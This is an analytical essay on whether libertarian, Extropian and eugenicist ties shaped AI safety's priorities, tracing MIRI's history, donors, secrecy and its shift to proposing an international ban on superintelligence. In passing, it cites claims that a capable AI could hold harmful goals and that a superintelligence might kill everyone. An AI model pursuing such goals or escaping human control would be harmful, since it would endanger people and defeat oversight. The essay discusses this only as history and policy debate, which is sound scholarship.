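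Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, write in a single sentence that scholars have faulted AI safety's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism for encouraging "ideological homogeneity" and excluding outsiders, citing Ahmed's paper and the TESCREAL paper. They add that AI safety has broadened in response to its critics. Neither of the cited papers surveyed people in the field about their beliefs. Both appeared in the same special issue of First Monday. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports that the issue's editors believed the industry's wealth and ideology limited what computer scientists could publish. Bo and colleagues collected 93 survey responses and conducted 17 interviews, but they asked about research on human subjects.

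The eugenics claim is more important to the argument in *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro. Following Gebru and Torres, they describe AI safety as deeply tied to eugenics and argue that this is why the field leaves out anti-Black racism. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers and overtook ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central.

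These figures are new and useful, but they measure what the field studies now and don't explain why. Part of the result also follows from the method. Each paper went into exactly one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while the definition of safety did not. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore normally count as ethics, even if its authors considered it safety research. Silva and Oduro could fairly reply that they took the definition from the institutions that now govern AI, and that the exclusion of discrimination is what they object to.

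Their own numbers allow a rough test of the eugenics explanation. They found 254 papers focused on race, 55 per cent of them at three ethics conferences. The other 114 or so were among the 67,582 papers at the general machine-learning and language conferences, or about one in 600. At that rate, about four of the 2,182 safety papers would focus on race, but none do. The gap is small, and the sorting rule could account for it. Neglect of race is also common across technical AI research, most of which the Extropians did not influence, so the safety field's Extropian origins are not needed to explain its neglect.

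Another paper criticises alignment research without tracing its intellectual origins. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of good scientific practice and found that none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. With only ten papers, the margin of error reaches 28 per cent, but anyone can repeat the check on a larger sample.

These few papers cannot measure AI safety's reputation, particularly since several were written to criticise the field or to reconcile it with AI ethics. They do show that critics now feel able to call AI safety insular, close to effective altruism and, in some cases, descended from eugenics, with a citation and no further argument. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes only the first complaint, suggesting that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths.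 The histories given by Roytburg and Miller, by Bo and colleagues, and by Silva and Oduro leave out neoreaction. In this literature, AI safety is hurt much more by its association with effective altruists and longtermists than by any association with Yarvin.

### When origins count against an idea

Philosophers call judging a claim true or false by its origin the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics, and all three were eugenicists. Researchers today use their methods to show that hiring software discriminates against Black applicants, and the methods' origin does not make those results wrong.

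Anyone can likewise examine the orthogonality thesis, the argument that a capable AI could have harmful goals, and look for a mistake, as Land did. People outside the milieu have had similar worries. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the field's culture to cybernetics as well as to transhumanism. It is hard to discredit an idea with several sources by criticizing only one of them. The philosopher Seth Lazar made a related complaint about TESCREAL, calling it highly polemical and saying it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

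Still, history can suggest where to look for a mistake. Eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity that ranks people, and much writing on superintelligence also treats it as something an agent can have more of. That might be a harmless simplification or a serious error. The habit's origin is a reason to check, but the check has to examine intelligence itself. Gebru and Torres's argument is strongest when they do this, as with the IQ scoring system, and weakest when they write "as a result" in place of evidence.

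An argument's origins matter more to people who can't check it themselves. A minister who hears that forty researchers expect a catastrophe will probably take their number as evidence that they are right. If all forty learned to think about AI from the same books and forums, and depend on the same few funders, their agreement is much weaker evidence than forty independent opinions, whatever the politics of the forums. Ahmed's study is directly relevant because it describes how people come to share those books, forums and funders.

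## Whether the ties shaped the field's priorities

Five features of early work on AI risk could plausibly have come from libertarians. The Singularity Institute planned for a small private team to solve the problem, expected little from governments, kept some of its research secret and did almost nothing about the harms AI was already causing. Several people around it were close to the companies building AI. A libertarian might have chosen all of this, but so might anyone who feared AI and had few allies, whatever their politics.

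The ties could have influenced priorities through donors or through ideas. If Thiel's money shaped the institute's priorities, those priorities should have appeared or grown stronger after he started giving and weakened after he stopped. Ideas from the Extropians' list reached Yudkowsky years before he had a large donor, so timing can't rule out their influence. The reasons people gave for a policy, and whether they kept to it once those reasons no longer applied, are better evidence of whether these ideas mattered.

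| Priority | Expected if libertarian ties caused it | Expected if something else did |
|---|---|---|
| A small private team | The plan follows Thiel's money, or its defenders say the state has no business building AI | The plan is older than the money, and its defenders say nobody else is doing the work |
| Distrust of regulation | Objections about liberty, which survive a change of mind about AI | Doubts about whether officials would understand, which fade as officials take an interest |
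| Secrecy | Worries about ownership or the state, and more openness after Thiel | Worries about helping others to build dangerous AI, whoever is paying |
| Little work on present harms | Opposition to rules against discrimination | A belief that these problems are smaller or easier |
| Closeness to AI companies | Links mainly through libertarian investors | Similar links through funders with other politics |

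### Safety came before Thiel

According to MIRI, by 2003, two years before Thiel's matching offer, Yudkowsky had turned from trying to build AI quickly to trying to make it safe. MIRI wrote this account later, but his writings from the time support it. He finished a long proposal called "Creating Friendly AI" in 2001, and his 2004 paper on humanity's considered wishes also came before the offer.

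The plan for a small private team is even older, since the institute existed to carry it out. Thiel decided to support an organisation whose members already had both the plan and the fear.

The institute had also settled on both before it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, so the move can't explain those choices. It probably does explain how a tiny nonprofit came to know a billionaire.

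Bostrom posted to the same libertarian email list as Yudkowsky and came to have much the same fear about AI, but he founded a university institute that published books and papers and had no plan to build an AI. If the list's politics had determined what its members did about AI, the two men's strategies should have been more similar.

### What MIRI told Karnofsky

On 27 October 2013, while Thiel was still a donor, Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, met three critics of their strategy: Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who now runs the AI company Anthropic. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, gives MIRI's reasons for that strategy in detail.

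Yudkowsky described the mission as "just go do it", because "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own". He did not insist that MIRI do it. He said that if he learned the National Security Agency had secretly been working on friendly AI and was far ahead, he would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on it. He did not object to the idea of a secret government superintelligence, which many libertarians would find alarming.

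Yudkowsky didn't trust the market to solve the problem either. When Steinhardt suggested that people would have a strong incentive to give AIs the right goals long before AIs became superhuman, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected the answer to be the same in thirty years.

Yudkowsky's doubts about governments concerned their competence. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, and Roosevelt acted on it. Yudkowsky thought a modern president would not act on such a letter. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest for officials to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and unfriendly AI. He put the limit of their understanding somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology.

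Amodei disagreed. He said that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns, and that NASA took asteroids seriously. Karnofsky thought it was not that hard to get powerful people to back caution about a technology once someone pointed out its military implications. In the meeting summary that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky replies "No, it is hard" to Karnofsky and Amodei's view that it is relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety.

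Libertarians often have a low opinion of officials, so this evidence doesn't rule out libertarian influence. But Yudkowsky had an equally low opinion of what companies would do, whereas libertarians usually trust companies more than governments. His three critics also worked in the Bay Area but disagreed with him, so the local culture can't have settled the question.

Academic indifference mattered more to MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky said that much of the strategy was informed by the thought that "Foresight tried academic engagement and it didn't work", referring to the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology group that hosted the debate between Hanson and Yarvin. By his account, a tie within this milieu did shape MIRI's priorities, but the lesson he drew, that professors would not listen, was not a libertarian idea.

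MIRI was still trying to engage universities, though. Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT, and Muehlhauser said he saw engaging academics as a large part of his job. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to go much further. He thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained, and that it needed to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant people working independently. Muehlhauser conceded it was reasonable to ask how a nonprofit could build a safe AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one.

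Muehlhauser also explained why he had moved MIRI from strategy research to mathematics at the start of 2013. He thought nobody else would make technical progress, and that trying to design a safe system was the only way to answer some strategic questions. Mathematics also attracted cleverer people and interested more academics. Other groups, including Bostrom's, had taken over the strategy research and the training in rationality. These reasons concern staff and the division of labour, and a left-wing director could have given them too.

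The transcript has weaknesses as evidence. The participants edited it before publication, partly for privacy. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also had a reason to give answers Karnofsky would like, because he advised a foundation rich enough to transform MIRI's budget. But they disagreed with him for most of the day, which suggests they weren't trying very hard to please him.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also didn't seem concerned about pleasing Thiel. In January 2014 they met Karnofsky again, and MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) includes a summary that all three men worked on. In it, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried that faster economic growth could be bad in the long run. They argued that money and extra researchers speed up work on AI's abilities more easily than work on its safety, so growth might bring dangerous AI before anyone knew how to control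 it. They were much less sure of this than of their main claims about AI. Thiel had been saying for years that the world badly needed faster technological progress, yet MIRI posted the summary on its website in a year when his foundation gave it $250,000.

They also saw limits to prediction markets, which Hanson and many libertarians favour. Muehlhauser mentioned the markets as a way to improve the world's decisions in general, but Yudkowsky pointed out that they work badly for existential risks, because in most of the interesting scenarios nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

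### Secrecy and the harms of existing AI

In the October meeting, Muehlhauser argued for secrecy on the grounds that "you can use FAI [friendly AI] knowledge to build AGI", and that somebody would. Yudkowsky added that getting the goals right would be about a tenth of the work on a friendly AI, and the rest would be building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard, so publishing a design for a safe AI would mean publishing most of a design for a dangerous one. Karnofsky expected people to become careful and cooperative once they recognised a danger, so he suggested looking at how they had handled other dangerous technologies.

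MIRI became more secretive after Thiel left. In 2018 it began keeping most of its new research private by default, for the same reason Muehlhauser had given five years earlier. If the secrecy had been a libertarian donor's preference, MIRI should have become more open by then.

The October transcript also bears on discrimination. Some years earlier, Bostrom had agreed to write a chapter on machine ethics for a handbook of AI and had asked Yudkowsky for help. Yudkowsky thought the field's existing problems were dull, so he made one up in which a bank's system is forbidden to look at race but rejects Black applicants anyway, because it has found something correlated with race. He said he was surprised when something very similar then happened. He called the problem "extremely crude and basic".

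MIRI's founder foresaw one of the central problems of AI ethics and did not pursue it. He faulted the people who built the lending system for not making its criteria transparent enough to check that it treated applicants fairly, which is not an argument for leaving banks alone. He said he moved on because the problem was too easy. He was wrong, since computer scientists have proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. Someone whose own loan was at stake might also have found the subject less dull. The group's membership therefore explains the neglect of the problem better than its views on regulation do, though neither the transcript nor the later literature can prove this.

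The neglect has continued since Thiel's involvement ended. Safety and ethics researchers still mostly work separately, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes two complaints that help keep them apart. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already hurting, while safety researchers say that demands for justice are hard to turn into engineering. Neither complaint depends on a view about how large government should be.

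### New donors, same research

The funders who replaced Thiel arrived over several years. Tallinn was already giving alongside him in 2011. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. The institute used most of the money for research grants, largely to people at universities. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, and large gifts from cryptocurrency investors followed from 2017.

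The new money made MIRI much bigger. Its revenue was about $0.9 million in 2010, and it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. The larger change was outside MIRI, where grants from Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for something like the academic field that Karnofsky had asked for in 2013.

MIRI's research barely changed at first after Thiel had gone and a funder from a different movement had arrived. In 2016 Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote in a public Q&A, *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, that the priorities MIRI had set out in 2014 were "largely unchanged". MIRI had added a second research programme, led by Jessica Taylor, which Soares called a natural result of hiring people with their own perspectives, not a change of strategy. He, Yudkowsky and one colleague had written the first programme when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers. This history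 is good evidence that the interests of a handful of staff decided what MIRI studied.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI millions of dollars although it wasn't convinced by MIRI's research. Its staff and advisers spent more than 100 hours, some of them in conversation with MIRI, trying to write a more detailed case for the research, but felt that the results did not capture MIRI's views very well.

This tests Thiel's influence more than the influence of libertarian money in general. Five of the twelve donors on MIRI's list of its largest contributors are cryptocurrency investors or developers, and cryptocurrency has always attracted libertarians. Three of the five are anonymous, so nobody outside MIRI can check their politics.

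The field grew closer to AI companies under the new funders. Thiel had invested in DeepMind and was among the first backers of OpenAI in December 2015. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Tallinn led the first big investment in Anthropic. Another investor was Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy and who has given heavily to Democratic campaigns. These funders, whatever their politics, seem to have wanted some influence over the companies or a share in them.

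### From opposing bans to proposing one

MIRI turned to governments after despairing of alignment research. In a post in April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In 2023 MIRI adopted a new strategy, whose main objectives included an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

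That November MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a forum on AI that four US senators had organised. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI as a nonprofit studying the technical challenges of making AI safe. By the following year MIRI was less discreet. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* argues that MIRI's demands are so large that "nothing but the full unvarnished message" will get people to act, and accepts that MIRI may lose some invitations by being blunt. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could still avert catastrophe.

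In November 2025, MIRI published a detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using today's safe applications. It would mainly limit the scale of AI training, and would also restrict some research. The training limits would be set in arithmetic operations, because training a more capable model generally takes more of them.

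Most libertarians would object to governments limiting how much computing private companies do on their own machines and forbidding scientists to investigate certain questions. In 2001 Yudkowsky would have objected too, partly because he thought bans left dangerous technology to rogue states and terrorists.

But that argument holds only if it matters who gets the technology first. Yudkowsky now thinks that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, regardless of who built it. If he is right, a responsible builder is no safer than a terrorist, and nothing is lost by stopping both. He changed his mind about bans after he changed his mind about whether anyone could make AI safe, as one would expect if his position on bans had always depended on his technical views.

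Some people would still call the new position libertarian in spirit. In November 2026 MIRI launched a public campaign, and *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence. Libertarians generally accept that nobody may endanger other people's lives without their consent, so a libertarian could support the treaty on those grounds. But enforcing it would need a great deal of the state power that libertarians fear.

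Officials had also become more interested in AI risk. MIRI says on its updates page that it has warned of extinction for over two decades and that the danger has "only recently" become known in the policy world. It started asking governments for help at about the time they became willing to listen. Yudkowsky's 2013 forecast that politicians could not grasp the problem was too pessimistic, and Karnofsky and Amodei were closer to the truth.

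People from other backgrounds have reached similar conclusions. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others. The essay recommended a deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. This plan is milder than MIRI's because companies would still build superintelligence, but slowly and in the open.

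MIRI has also sought support across the political spectrum. Its June update, *Announcing* (2026), lists an interview with the left-wing British outlet Novara Media, an appearance on Fox News, and an event on banning superintelligence at Yale's Buckley Institute, which is named after a famous conservative. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) marks a year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book of that name, and notes that the book's admirers ranged from the actress Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

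If libertarian donors had made their support depend on MIRI's politics, they should have stopped giving when it called for a treaty. The early evidence is ambiguous. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and raised about $3.4 million, well short of its $6 million goal. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) suggests that low cryptocurrency prices may have reduced giving by cryptocurrency donors. That is plausible, but some of those donors may have disliked the new strategy. However, people who had given to MIRI before supplied 62 per cent of the direct donations, so many of its old supporters had stayed.

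Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave it $10 million, about six times what Thiel's foundation has given in total. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. The anonymous donor is probably the Ethereum investor listed among MIRI's large contributors for 2026, whose place on the list fits a gift of that size. If so, someone from an industry founded partly to escape government control funded a campaign for government control of AI.

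Both men gave to MIRI after it had chosen its direction. Thiel first gave after it turned to safety, and Moskovitz made his gift about three years after it turned to policy.

### Effects that dates cannot rule out

Donors can shape a field without changing anybody's mind, by choosing which groups survive. Thiel supplied about a third of the institute's donations in 2010. Without him, it might have stayed too small to attract the people and money that came later, or Tallinn might have given more. If the richest person interested in AI in 2006 had been a civil-rights campaigner, a different group might have grown, with discrimination as its top priority, and Yudkowsky might have remained an obscure blogger. This is the best argument that Thiel influenced the field's priorities, but it is very hard to test, though Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that the fear of AI would have reached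 the public without the institute.

The influence of libertarian ideas on Yudkowsky is just as hard to measure. MIRI turned to governments twenty years after he turned to safety. A group of former civil servants would probably have done so sooner, although in 2005 they would have struggled to find an official, or even an AI researcher, who took them seriously. MIRI's leaders had at least thought of halting AI development. Muehlhauser said in the October 2013 meeting that safer approaches would be open to them if they could "convince the whole world to stop building AI", but he treated this as a hypothetical.

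By then Karnofsky and Amodei were telling them that powerful people would listen. Yudkowsky's low opinion of governments can therefore explain the ten years after that meeting better than it can explain the rest of the delay. He may have got that opinion from the Extropians, from watching governments, or from both.
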